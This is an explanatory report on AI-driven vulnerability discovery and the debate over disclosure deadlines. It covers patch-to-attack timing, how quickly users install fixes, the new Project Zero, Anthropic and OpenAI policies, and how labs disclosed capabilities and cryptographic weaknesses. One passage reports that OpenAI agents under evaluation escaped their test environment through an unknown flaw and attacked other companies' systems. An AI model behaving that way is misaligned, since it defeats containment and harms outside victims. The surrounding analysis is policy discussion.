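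Madhavapeddy's experiment is better evidence. Before the fix was public, he told an AI agent roughly what the flaw was about, and it found the flaw. *Zehn Minuten vom Patch zum Angriff* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the agent built a working exploit against a local server in less than a minute. Claude Fable had refused the task, so Madhavapeddy used the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro. He knew that a flaw existed and where to look, but an attacker can learn both from a public fix.

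### What the records of attacks show

If attackers were routinely doing what these models can do, attacks should now follow fixes sooner than they used to. The available measures conflict on whether that gap has shortened.

| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA listings, median | CVE record appears | CISA lists the flaw as exploited | 2 to 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026 |
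| Public exploits, median | CVE record appears | First exploit code becomes public | 1 to 2 days from 2020 to 2025, 5 days in 2026 |
| Mandiant, mean | Patch comes out | First observed attack | 63 days in 2018–2019, 5 days in 2023, about −7 days in 2025 |

Lbath and colleagues calculated the first two rows and cited the third. By their measures, nothing has sped up, and public exploit code now takes slightly longer to appear. Mandiant's average, however, has fallen by 70 days.

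Part of the explanation is that a few extreme cases can change a mean a lot while hardly affecting a median. Suppose attackers exploit ten flaws in a year, seven of them starting three days after the patch and three starting 30 days before it. The mean time from patch to attack is −6.9 days and the median is 3 days. If the three early attacks had started only 10 days before the patch, the mean would be −0.9 days and the median would still be 3.

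Patch diffing also can't fully explain the fall in Mandiant's figure. Attackers who learn of a flaw from its patch can pull the average down towards zero but never below it. An average of −7 days means many attacks began before there was a patch, so those attackers must have learned of the flaws some other way. And most of the fall had happened by 2023, before AI models were finding flaws in real software.

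The CISA median is also limited because it measures time from the CVE record, which can appear long after the fix. Cohttp's record is dated 29 August in OSV's *CVE-2026-82481* (2026), 15 days after the fix became public. If the requests in Madhavapeddy's logs were real attacks, they came ten minutes after the fix but 15 days before the record. Such delays may be growing. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, said in a comment Willison quotes that GitHub used to assign him a CVE ID in two or three days and now takes three or four weeks. A later record shortens the measured time even if attackers behave as before.

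The measured time ends only when CISA has reliable evidence of an attack and lists the flaw. If gathering that evidence takes a couple of days, the median can't show whether attackers needed two days or two hours.

The median also covers only flaws that CISA listed within 90 days of the record. If difficult flaws that once took attackers six months to exploit now take three weeks, they enter the sample for the first time, as some of its slower cases. Faster attacks could therefore push the median up.

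The two sets of figures can both be right, because attackers have been using more zero-days, or using them for longer before a patch, while the typical listed flaw still reaches CISA's list within days of its record. The flat median doesn't rule out a modest acceleration, but a large wave of attacks built from patches would probably have shown up in the data. Lbath and colleagues also cite VulnCheck's finding that the share of flaws exploited by the day of disclosure has stayed flat.

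The attack data stop in mid-July 2026, only about five weeks after Anthropic described its Firefox tests, so attackers' behavior may have changed since then. Attackers may also have had little reason to hurry, because an exploit is only one part of an attack. Xiao and colleagues point out that attackers also have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. An attacker with several exploits that still work on thousands of unpatched machines gains little from having a new one on the first day.

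### How long users take to install a fix

A faster exploit does more damage when users are slow to update. Lbath and colleagues cite research covering 8.4 million vulnerable machines, in which silent automatic updates took 27 days to patch half the machines and manual updates took 41. If every unpatched machine has the same chance of being updated each day, the share still unpatched after *t* days is

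2^(−*t*/*h*)

where *h* is the time it takes to patch half of them.

| Exploit ready after | Still unpatched, silent updates | Still unpatched, manual updates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 97% | 98% |
| 30 days | 46% | 60% |
| 45 days | 31% | 47% |

With silent updates, the average machine is exposed to an exploit for 18 days if the exploit takes 30 days to build, and for 38 days if it takes one day. To bring the 38 days back down to 18, the software's maker would have to patch half the machines in about 13 days instead of 27.

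Some organisations already do better than that. Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages updates for companies, typically offers a patch to 90% of a company's machines within seven days and forces a restart on day 11. Others are much slower. Lbath and colleagues report that Verizon found organisations had fully dealt with only 26% of known exploited flaws in 2025.

Distributors add a delay that users cannot shorten. After cohttp's maintainers released their fix, Debian's *CVE-2026-82481* page still listed the package as vulnerable in every current version, including the one under development.

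Other machines may never get a fix. The emergency patches that the PHP developers released in October 2026 covered only PHP 8.2 and later, because the project no longer supports older versions. Greig cites an analysis by VirusTotal, a Google malware-scanning service, that found PHP at 5.1 million internet addresses. At least 758,000, or 15%, reported an unsupported version. Only 85,000, under 2%, had been running the newest releases from just before the emergency.

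These counts can include machines that are no longer vulnerable, because some distributors repair old versions without changing the version number. The PHP team had helped to coordinate such repairs. Cisco's security researchers were more pessimistic and estimated that about half of vulnerable PHP systems might never receive a patch.

If a machine will never be patched, an exploit that takes longer to develop only postpones the danger. The owner has to upgrade to a supported version, put the machine behind a firewall or take it offline, which requires knowing that the flaw exists and how serious it is.

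### Withholding the details after a patch

Some finders publish only a short notice when the patch comes out and hold back the technical explanation and the exploit while users update. Project Zero waits 30 days, and others wait 45. With silent updates, 46% of machines would still be unpatched when the details are published after 30 days, compared with 31% after 45 days.

Withholding the explanation of a flaw protects users only if attackers need it. Mythos Preview built its eight Firefox exploits without one, so withholding it would not have protected users of those flaws from an attacker with a similar model. It might have helped with the other ten flaws. Xiao and colleagues did not repeat the test with the finders' reports, so nobody knows how many more exploits the model would have built, or how much sooner.

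Withholding an exploit still slows attackers who could not build their own, even with a model's help, but only until somebody else publishes one. Davidson (2025), in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*, describes reporting a severe flaw in React to Meta on 29 November 2025. React's developers released the patch on 3 December, and Davidson initially kept his exploits private. About 30 hours later, someone else's working exploit was circulating, and he published his own within hours. A 30-day wait would have kept his exploits secret for about 29 days after attackers had another one. React2Shell attracted enormous attention, though, and an exploit for a flaw in an obscure library might take much longer to appear.

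The practice also leaves defenders short of information. Administrators who cannot install every update at once may choose badly which to install first if the notices are vague. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14, and it gained complete control of the machine through one rated unlikely. An administrator who relied on the rating would have left that patch until later.

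People who maintain old or modified copies of the software need to understand the flaw before they can fix it themselves. Security companies need to know what an attack looks like before they can detect one. Both can use AI models to reconstruct the missing details, as attackers do, but each then has to repeat the finder's work, and a small hosting company may have nobody to do it.

Finders can avoid much of this harm by publishing what defenders need immediately and delaying what mainly helps attackers. For the image library, the notice on release day could say that a malicious image can take over the machine, list the affected versions, and advise anyone who can't update to stop accepting images from strangers. It could also tell security companies to look for files whose stated length is false, since the patch already reveals that much. The researcher could hold back the crashing file,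 and a working exploit if she had one, for 30 days. That would deter only the least capable attackers, but defenders would lose very little.

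## Proposed replacements for the 90-day deadline

In November 2026, Google Project Zero and Anthropic announced within three days of each other that the 90-day deadline was too long. Project Zero will shorten its deadline in two steps, and Anthropic will allow 30 days for serious flaws from January 2027. OpenAI commits to no deadline, and some open-source maintainers doubt that keeping flaws secret is still worthwhile. All of them agree that AI has made flaws easier to find, but they disagree about how long maintainers should have to fix them.

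### Project Zero: 60 days, then 30

In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) calls Project Zero's new rule "Full X". Under this rule, the team publishes each flaw X days after reporting it, whether or not a fix exists. X is now 90 and will fall to 60 on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028.

Full 90 abolishes the 14-day grace period and the 30 days that users had to install a fix before details appeared. If a company releases a fix on day 89, the details now appear on day 90 instead of day 119. A company that finishes early does better than before, because a fix on day 20 now gives its users 70 days to install it before the details appear, instead of 30.

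Silvanovich argues that attackers can work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so withholding the details creates a false sense of secrecy. She calls this assumption a "reasonable, though imperfect, model" of how attackers behave. The model fits Anthropic's Firefox tests better than it fits the records of real attacks.

She also gives an administrative reason for the new rule. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and it often had to write to a company several times to agree on whether a bug was fixed. Software can apply the new rule without the company's agreement. The remaining exceptions are for flaws under attack, flaws that others have already made public, and cases where the company asks for publication. Project Zero will also occasionally make an exception for hardware, as it did for Spectre and Meltdown.

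The companies that receive the most reports from Project Zero persuaded it not to go straight to 30 days. They warned that an abrupt change would expose users while repair processes were still improving, and would lead companies to fix Project Zero's bugs before more severe ones from other finders. They also warned that some companies might decide they could not meet the deadline and stop trying. This last concern reflects a real limit of deadlines, which only motivate companies that have some chance of meeting them.

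Many companies are not ready for a 30-day deadline. The 2026 reports that Project Zero listed as resolved by early November had taken 48 days on average, which is too slow for a 30-day deadline but within a 60-day one. Some of that time is due to monthly release schedules, so companies could probably release patches faster, but they would have less time to test them. In the week before 18 November, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and two US government agencies. Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*, linked them to a rush to patch. If that is right, hurried patches were already causing outages when the usual deadline was 90 days.

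### Anthropic: 30 days or 45

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) sets a deadline of 30 days for flaws of high or critical severity and 45 days for all others, starting with reports made on 1 January 2027. Reports already open on that date keep the 90-day deadline. If a maintainer does not respond, Anthropic will aim to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30. Once a patch is available, it will withhold full technical details for 30 days, down from 45. The seven-day limit for flaws under active attack does not change.

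Anthropic will negotiate a different date when a fix is hard to deploy, as in critical infrastructure, or requires a change to a technical standard. The new deadlines also do not cover flaws that an AI model found and no human has reviewed, such as those from OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects. *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026) notes that the company did not say which deadline applies to those findings. It makes sense not to impose a disclosure deadline on a maintainer for a flaw that may not exist, but some unreviewed findings are real, and other people's models can find those too.

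Anthropic's reasons for the change are that rediscovery has become more likely and that models now help write fixes. The announcement includes no rediscovery rate, though duplicate reports elsewhere support the first claim. The second reason is weaker for projects like curl, where deciding whether a report is real takes longer than fixing the flaw.

A maintainer who has seen one deadline pass without consequence also has some reason to doubt the next. In mid-November, Anthropic was still withholding reports of high- and critical-severity flaws that had passed its existing 90-day deadline. It gave those maintainers another 30 days and said it would then publish. Publishing will make its deadlines credible again, but may give attackers a batch of unfixed flaws all at once.

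### Dates set by agreement

In *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), OpenAI left its disclosure timelines "open-ended by default". It expected its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, which might take more time and collaboration to resolve.

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no fixed deadline for disclosure. OpenAI usually publishes only with the maintainer's consent. It may publish without consent, for example when it has credible evidence of attacks, when the maintainer does not respond, or when the maintainer has not acted "with appropriate diligence". It can also report the flaw to a body such as CISA instead of publishing it.

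OpenAI's approach, which sets no fixed deadline, is close to the older practice in which the maintainer chose the date, except that OpenAI reserves the right to publish if it decides the maintainer is taking too long. Since nobody can predict when OpenAI will decide that, a company that would rather work on something else has little reason to hurry. A maintainer who is already working as fast as possible loses nothing from the lack of a date.

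OpenAI drew on the PHP2Shell response for a separate process, meant for critical flaws that affect many products. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes five stages:

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw, then build and test a fix. They also use AI models to look for ways around the fix and for related flaws.
2. Organisations that need time to prepare, such as distributors, hosting companies and makers of web application firewalls, get early notice.
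3. The responders bring in governments. For PHP, these included CISA, two White House bodies and international partners.
4. Once the fix and the publication plan are stable, the maintainers tell more distributors, service providers and operators.
5. After the release, the responders publish guidance and help operators install the fix.

Who hears about a vulnerability early depends on what an organisation does to protect others, how long it needs, and whether it can handle sensitive information. These criteria are better than size alone because they favour companies that protect others over equally large ones that would protect only themselves. Participants receive only the information their work requires, such as signs of an attack to look for or a working proof of concept. The maintainers make the final choice, though an unpaid maintainer may not know which hosting companies to tell.

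Zorz reports that the responders would reconsider the disclosure date if attackers exploit the flaw, if it leaks, if a public patch reveals it, or if stalled repairs put users at greater risk. These conditions give participants some shared grounds for ending an embargo early, which the PHP vendors lacked. But they do not settle whether a failed attack counts as exploitation, the point on which Chainguard and the PHP Foundation disagreed. The process also does not specify how long disclosure periods should be, and OpenAI has asked maintainers and researchers for their views on this.

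Red Hat, one of the largest Linux distributors, also prefers to set disclosure dates by agreement. Writing for the company in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, Fox (2026) argues that AI's speed cannot override the need for a process built on people and trust. Red Hat's disclosure policy still prefers short embargoes of less than 30 days, ending on a date that the parties choose together. Red Hat therefore has to persuade the other parties to accept a timeline similar to the one Anthropic can impose.

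Red Hat's *Beyond automation* gives some idea of the human work involved. Copy Fail had produced 1,132 support cases by 12 May 2026, less than two weeks after Theori published it. Some customers depended on poorly supported applications that tend to break when the operating system changes, and they clearly needed people to advise them. The case count is weaker evidence of how long a flaw should stay secret before publication, because Red Hat had no private warning of Copy Fail through the distributors' list.

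### Whether secrecy is still worth the effort

Valsorda, who once led security for the Go programming language, questions the exchange behind coordinated disclosure. For years he told new colleagues that maintainers may ignore ordinary bug reports but must answer anyone who reports a security flaw. The finder supplied a rare insight and kept it private, and in return the maintainer responded quickly and gave credit. He now thinks the insight is easy to get, because maintainers and attackers can both get it from a model, and that secrecy and embargoes matter much less than they did.

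He does not propose a specific number of days. He advises maintainers to spend their time sorting real flaws from false ones, fixing the real ones quickly and preventing new ones, perhaps by having a model check each code change automatically. He had recently argued that curl went too far when it stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month, but by the time he wrote, he could no longer show that answering such reports was the best way to protect users.

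The cohttp maintainer Madhavapeddy also thinks conventional embargoes no longer give defenders extra time. Linux kernel maintainers already ask people who find flaws with AI to treat those flaws as public.

In April 2026, Stanley asked the oss-security mailing list whether he should stop using embargoes for AI-found flaws. His large projects allowed embargoes of at most 90 days, but they had so many private reports that accidental disclosures were breaking embargoes before distributors had enough warning. Developers were also pasting secret reports into public AI services for help with fixes. If he made reports public as soon as they arrived, many more people could help.

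Stanley's colleagues replied that some business contracts forbid AI companies from training on customers' data, and that new data took about six months to reach a public model. That would make leaks through training a minor worry for a 90-day embargo, at least for now. They also objected that finding the same flaw with a model still takes time and money. Stanley settled on a milder rule of avoiding embargoes unless they are necessary.

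Greg Dahlman, replying to Stanley, thought the answer should depend on how someone found the flaw, for example with a small model on a desktop computer or through a search on which a company spent tens of thousands of dollars. He added that dropping an embargo does not produce a fix, and that it interrupts developers more often.

Lucas Holt, who works on the free operating system MidnightBSD, answered Stanley on behalf of hobbyists. He argued that someone with a day job cannot immediately fix a flaw published during working hours, and that an early warning may not protect a small project if nobody else is looking for its flaws. Holt did not expect 90 days, but he asked for a few days' notice and a proposed patch from any finder who intends to go public.

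### Two cases under each rule

PHP2Shell and a hypothetical overloaded volunteer are useful test cases because they strain a deadline in different ways. The PHP fix took 71 days from the first report on 11 August. The volunteer receives 200 genuine, distinct reports on one day and fixes one flaw every ten days.

The table assumes that repairs take equally long under every rule. "A few days" means five.

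| Rule | PHP2Shell | One volunteer with 200 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Publish on receipt | Public 71 days before the fix | All 200 public at once |
| A few days (Holt) | Public on 16 August, 66 days before the fix | All 200 public on day 5 |
| 30 days (Anthropic for serious flaws, Project Zero from 2028) | Public on 10 September, 41 days before the fix | 3 fixed, 197 public |
| 45 days (CERT/CC's standing period, Anthropic for other flaws) | Public on 25 September, 26 days before the fix | 4 fixed, 196 public |
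| 60 days (Project Zero from February 2027) | Public on 10 October, 11 days before the fix | 6 fixed, 194 public |
| 90 days | Fixed 19 days before the deadline of 9 November | 9 fixed, 191 public |
| No fixed period (OpenAI) | Secret until the fix, unless OpenAI decides otherwise | No set date; the last fix comes after 2,000 days |
| Agreed date (Red Hat) | Possible, but far beyond the preferred 30 days | 200 dates to agree |

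The exceptions in Anthropic's policy could change these results. PHP2Shell was critical, so the 30-day deadline would normally apply, but Anthropic might well have made an exception because a fix involving nearly 100 vendors was hard to deploy. Anthropic also promises to agree on a sustainable pace before sending one project a large number of findings, which should prevent 200 reports from arriving together. OpenAI's five-stage process fits PHP2Shell very well, but OpenAI designed the process from that case, so this is hardly an independent test. Nobody could run the process for each of 200 reports to a single volunteer.

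#### When publication would help

The assumption that repairs never speed up is unfair to short deadlines, whose whole purpose is to speed them up. A small extension of the earlier worked example shows how much faster they would have to become. Suppose secrecy costs users *s* a day, and publication without a patch costs them *p* a day. If *R* days of work remain, staying silent until the fix costs *s* × *R*. Publishing now is better for users only if the remaining work then goes more than

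*p* / *s*

times as fast. With the earlier figures of $25,000 and $1,000, it would have to go 25 times as fast. If rediscovery is frequent and secrecy costs $10,000 a day, 2.5 times is enough. The ratio also falls if users can protect themselves once they know about the flaw.

On 10 September the PHP team was still 41 days from releasing a fix. Publication would have had to cut this to less than two days in the first case, or about 16 in the second. Neither seems likely, because three full-time developers were already working day and night. The team might have finished earlier if it had known in August that a 30-day deadline was coming. But OpenAI was still reporting new ways to reach the flaws on 18 September, so a fix released on 10 September could have missed some of them.

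The same ratio partly supports Stanley. A popular project that publishes its reports may attract enough outside help to work 2.5 times as fast. For the same speedup, the volunteer with 200 reports would need others to contribute 1.5 times as much work as the volunteer does, which is unlikely for a little-known image library.

Short deadlines therefore suit companies that could assign more engineers but have not. For them, a firm 60-day deadline is a reasonable next step, and a 30-day deadline may become reasonable if repair times keep falling.

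### Periods that vary

A rule could also vary the deadline from case to case. Anthropic varies its deadline by severity, but Silvanovich rejects this because attackers are no more likely to find a severe flaw than a mild one. She is right about the likelihood, but a severe flaw does more damage if attackers find it. In the worked example, the best deadline was about 57 days when the burden on the maintainer was included. For a flaw four times as harmful and no harder to fix, it would be about 28 days.

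Deadlines that depend on a flaw's rating are hard to apply because finders and maintainers rate flaws differently. At the rates Garrity found, Anthropic's 30-day deadline would apply to about 183 of 200 reports under Claude's ratings and about 103 under the maintainers'. Human review before reporting should narrow this gap but probably won't close it.

A more direct reason to shorten the deadline is that others could easily rediscover the flaw. Following Dahlman's distinction, a finder could allow 30 days if a cheap open-weight model can find the flaw without a hint, and 90 days if only an expensive search can. The finder would have to repeat the test, because the flaw may become easier to find within months.

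PHP2Shell shows the danger of using this test alone. Three finders had reported the flaws within two weeks, so the flaws would have counted as easy to find and received the shorter period. Easy rediscovery made the repair more urgent, but the PHP team had no additional developers to do it. A rule should therefore shorten the period only for maintainers who can fix flaws faster under pressure.

If deadlines depended on capacity to fix flaws, companies could employ too few people and ask for more time. Finders could avoid this by reserving longer deadlines for projects with unpaid maintainers and basing them on how quickly each project has fixed earlier flaws. They should publish the formula in advance. Project Zero's deadlines have worked partly because companies could not bargain over them, and a published formula would keep more of that advantage than negotiating over each bug. Software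 could also apply the formula, which would address much of Silvanovich's concern about workload.

### Limits on the number of reports

For the volunteer, the number of reports matters more than the deadline. A maintainer can meet a deadline only if the finder has no more reports open at once than the maintainer can fix in that time. For this volunteer, the limit is three reports with a 30-day deadline and nine with a 90-day one. The finder can report the most dangerous flaws first and send another report each time the volunteer fixes one.

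Anthropic's promise of a sustainable pace is a version of this. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* also consults the maintainer at the start of each engagement, and security engineers review its findings before the maintainer sees them.

A limit on reports makes the deadline fair, but it leaves most of the queue with the finder instead of the maintainer. The volunteer still needs 2,000 days, or about five and a half years, to fix all 200 flaws, and does not yet know about most of them. Suppose 40 of the flaws are easy to find, and the median time for someone else to find one is 30 days. Other people would find nearly 20 of them in the first month, while the volunteer could fix only three.

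Finders who have more money than the projects they examine can help by sending a tested patch with every report. If this reduced the work from ten days to two per flaw, the volunteer could fix all 200 flaws in 400 days and have 15 reports open at a time under a 30-day deadline. Anthropic includes a patch or workaround where it can, and offers some maintainers six months of free access to Claude. Melissa Hathaway, a former White House cybersecurity official, goes further in an article whose abstract appears in Schneier (2026), *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*. She wants governments and companies to coordinate patching on a large scale and invest in automated repair.

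Limits also have to cover all finders together. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each kept three reports open with the same volunteer, the volunteer would have nine open reports but could fix only three in 30 days. A coordinator such as CERT/CC could keep a shared count for each small project and tell finders when there was room for another report. The coordinator would need only the number of open reports, so anyone who stole the list would learn which projects were behind but not what their flaws were.

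## How AI labs have disclosed dangerous capabilities and incidents

An AI lab that reports a flaw in PHP is in much the same position as any other finder. But the lab also has its own models' capabilities to disclose, such as a new model's ability to build working exploits unaided, as well as incidents in which a model has already broken into something or misled someone.

Disclosures of flaws, dangerous capabilities and incidents help outsiders in different ways. A maintainer who learns of a flaw can fix it. Outsiders can't remove a capability from a lab's model, so they can only strengthen their own defences before attackers get a similar capability. The victims of an incident need to know what the model did to their systems so they can repair the damage and look for more.

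A single event can involve all three. In July 2026, according to Lbath and colleagues, agents that OpenAI was evaluating used a previously unknown flaw to escape their test environment. They then attacked several other systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then had a flaw that someone needed to fix, a capability that other labs would want to test for, and break-ins that the victims needed to know about.

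### The release of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) made public what Claude Mythos Preview could do. Many of the launch partners had already been using the model for several weeks, and Anthropic had been discussing its offensive and defensive abilities with US officials. The partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Microsoft. Mosk found that the partners' disclosures of flaws nearly doubled in March, so an outsider might have noticed that something had changed.

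Anthropic described the model's capabilities openly but released details of the flaws it found gradually. It announced that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser, and published benchmark scores and a long description of the model's abilities and safety tests. It gave details only of flaws that maintainers had patched. One of these had existed in OpenBSD for 27 years and let attackers crash any machine running the operating system. Another, in the video library FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

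For many unpatched flaws, Anthropic published only cryptographic fingerprints like those in its ledger, which could not show that a flaw was real or serious. Government testers with access to the model provided better evidence. Britain's AI Security Institute, in results that Mosk cites, found that Mythos Preview solved 73% of its expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could solve a year earlier. The model also completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network in three of ten attempts, although nobody was defending the network. People without access to the model could not check these results themselves, whereas a maintainer who receives a proof of concept can run it.

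#### Who got access, and who did not

Besides the launch partners, Anthropic gave the model to more than 40 unnamed organisations that build or maintain critical software. This favoured large organisations over small ones, as early notice of a single flaw does.

Anthropic's existing terms shut out Russian companies, such as Kaspersky, as well as Chinese ones. Mosk notes that since September 2025 the terms have also barred companies with majority owners in unsupported countries, wherever the companies operate. Glasswing also left out independent researchers, a large part of the group that coordinated disclosure had long relied on. About 7,200 people and teams outside the software companies received credit for finding at least one flaw in 2024.

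JPMorganChase was a partner, while other large banks heard about the risk from their regulators. According to Reuters reports cited by Mosk, the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve warned bank chief executives within days of the announcement.

On 2 June, eight weeks after the launch, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Mosk says these were in more than 15 countries. On 6 October, Anthropic let security professionals apply to an expanded programme that included a later model, Mythos 5.1. By then, the US government was also influencing access. Notices on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page show that Mythos 5 became unavailable for a time and that Anthropic restored it to a set of US organisations after the government approved.

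In April, Anthropic set itself a 90-day limit, but only for publishing a report on what it had learned and which flaws its partners had fixed. It gave no date for wider access to Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. People outside an embargo still get the fix on an agreed date. Companies outside Glasswing had no date to plan around, though they could reasonably guess that rival models would catch up within months, as GLM 5.3 soon did.

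Labs had restricted models before Anthropic did. In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2, an early text generator, in stages from February to November because it feared that people would use the full version to mass-produce misleading text. That concern was about possible misuse, whereas Anthropic's model had already found thousands of software flaws.

### Two cryptographic results that labs could publish

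Cryptography is a harder case than ordinary software. A maintainer can fix a mistake in one program's encryption code, but if the underlying mathematics is weak, every program that uses it is weak, even if the code is correct. The only repair is then to move everyone to a different algorithm.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Mythos Preview attacked HAWK, a method for digital signatures, which let a computer check that a message or website is genuine. HAWK's designers had entered it in a competition run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to find signatures that even a quantum computer could not forge. The attack was the first big AI result of this kind, and it harmed nobody because nobody yet relied on HAWK.

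HAWK's security depends on the difficulty of a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that certain hidden symmetries in the lattice would allow an attack, but did not know whether anyone could find one in HAWK's. Mythos Preview found one in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000, with occasional direction from a researcher who was not an expert in the field. For the smallest version of HAWK, this reduced the work needed to recover a secret key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to attack.

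Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and published on 28 July, giving them four to eight weeks' notice. It also sent advance copies to the US government and industry partners, and timed the announcement to coincide with a post to NIST's public mailing list. The newsletter qtonicquantum reported that HAWK was withdrawn 17 hours after publication, but noted that the designers had already had weeks to check the mathematics.

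This was ordinary coordinated disclosure, and it worked well. It also showed that cryptographic attacks can be slow to verify, which is seldom a problem with software flaws. Alongside the HAWK attack, Anthropic published a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Mythos Preview devised the AES attack in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. Reporting such a result immediately risks reporting a mistake, but checking it first means keeping it secret for longer.

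#### The lattice results

In November an internal Claude model produced several results about lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind NIST's new standards for resisting quantum computers. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reported that the models involved were unreleased. Anthropic gave the results to several outside cryptographers on 16 November and published them 14 days later. The same day, those cryptographers and their colleagues published a review, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). (CIRG is the Cryptography Incident Review Group.)

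The review mattered because the headline result sounds alarming. It is a quantum attack whose cost, ignoring smaller factors, grows as

*n*^(*c* log *n*)

where *n* is the size of each structured block in the lattice and *c* rises with the number of blocks. For large *n* this grows far more slowly than an exponential such as 2^*n*. But NIST's standards keep *n* at 256 and gain security by adding blocks. With logarithms to base 2, the cost at that size is 2^(64*c*), so a *c* of 16 already means 2^1024 operations. CIRG estimated that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the standards. Older attacks are much cheaper and are still hopeless.

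CIRG expected others to improve the attack but advised everyone to keep moving to the new standards. Without that advice, an organisation could easily have taken the announcement as a reason to stop. Giving a few independent experts two weeks' notice was enough to prevent this.

CIRG also asked AI labs to publish which systems they attacked without success and how much effort they spent on each. Anthropic had done some of this by stating that it found no better non-quantum attack on any mainstream lattice system. A failed attack by a very strong model is useful evidence that a system is safe, and publishing it gives attackers little help.

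### Weaknesses in cryptography now in use

In July, Anthropic asked what researchers should do if a model broke cryptography already in use. It hoped that academics, companies and governments would work out an answer together, though they had very little time.

On 2 December, the White House's cyber office (ONCD), the NSA, and CISA announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies did not consider this an "immediate and widespread threat". But the NSA separately told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption at once, *Feds* reported (Matishak and Martin, 2026).

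The next day Ollie Whitehouse, the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and unrelated to the lattice results. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reported that the agency had heard of it from the US through classified channels. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms. He did not expect criminals to be able to use the discovery.

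Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) identified themselves as the finders on 5 December. Each had separately found weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models and promptly told the US government. They are withholding their methods and the discovery dates. A date might show roughly how strong a model has to be to find the weaknesses, which would help anyone deciding whether to try.

The two companies have not revealed whether they found the same weakness. If they did, the only two organisations known to have succeeded found it within months of each other, and a third might soon find it too. Both companies acknowledge that labs outside the United States are also doing such research.

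#### The case for keeping the method secret

No disclosure deadline in use for software would suit this flaw. A 90-day deadline, counted from the public warning, would expire on 2 March 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know exactly what the flaw is and have strong reasons to act quickly, expect to finish moving their own systems only in the first half of 2027. Britain aims to move its highest-priority systems by the end of 2030. Publishing the attack in March would expose nearly everyone who had not yet moved.

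Moving to stronger encryption also doesn't protect messages that someone has already recorded. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the NSA's warning that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to read later. Each month that people keep using weak encryption adds to what these adversaries can eventually read. So there was a strong case for warning people early without revealing how the attack works.

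#### What the vague warning cost

Withholding the names of the algorithms is harder to defend. Tsai quotes Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, who wrote that his company had been briefed and advised people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two main methods in today's web encryption. Tsai also quotes Filippo Valsorda, who had only the public guidance. He inferred from the algorithms the NSA singled out that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably much weaker than believed, while RSA and a larger curve might do as a stopgap.

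An administrator might switch to the larger curve for a year if they believed Valsorda, but would not bother if they believed Prince. The officials who could have settled the question stayed silent, and NIST did not name any algorithms in its 3 December statement either.

Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, fears that people will now rush through a huge upgrade without the years of planning that preceded the year 2000 computer problem. A hurried migration can itself take down important systems. Bitcoin, which depends on elliptic curves, fell sharply in value after the announcement, which is some evidence of alarm. But the warning also led Google and Mozilla to speed up their own migrations, as intended.

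Officials may have hoped that attackers would waste effort on the wrong algorithms, which could still happen if Valsorda is mistaken. But his reasoning was public within about a day, and a foreign intelligence agency could have followed the same clues. Chainguard found the PHP flaws with much less information. By 3 December, official confirmation of the names would probably have given capable attackers little new information and helped everyone else choose what to replace first.

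#### Who decides

The labs reported to a government that both protects codes and breaks them, and the Vulnerabilities Equities Process exists to weigh that conflict. The NSA runs that process, but this does not mean it delayed the warning here. Outsiders do not know when the labs made their reports, or whether the NSA had already found the weaknesses. Soghoian calls that the underlying question, and complains that the briefed experts are, as he understands it, sworn to secrecy.

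Two unnamed sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, according to a Reuters report carried in The Jerusalem Post as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. One source said Anthropic's pause began in October. If these discoveries prompted that pause, the government knew about them for at least a month before it warned the public.

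The same sources said the NSA was considering requiring security clearances and a "first look" at significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal rules. Soghoian says the agency shut the research down. The sources described only a request, though a company may not feel free to refuse one from the NSA.

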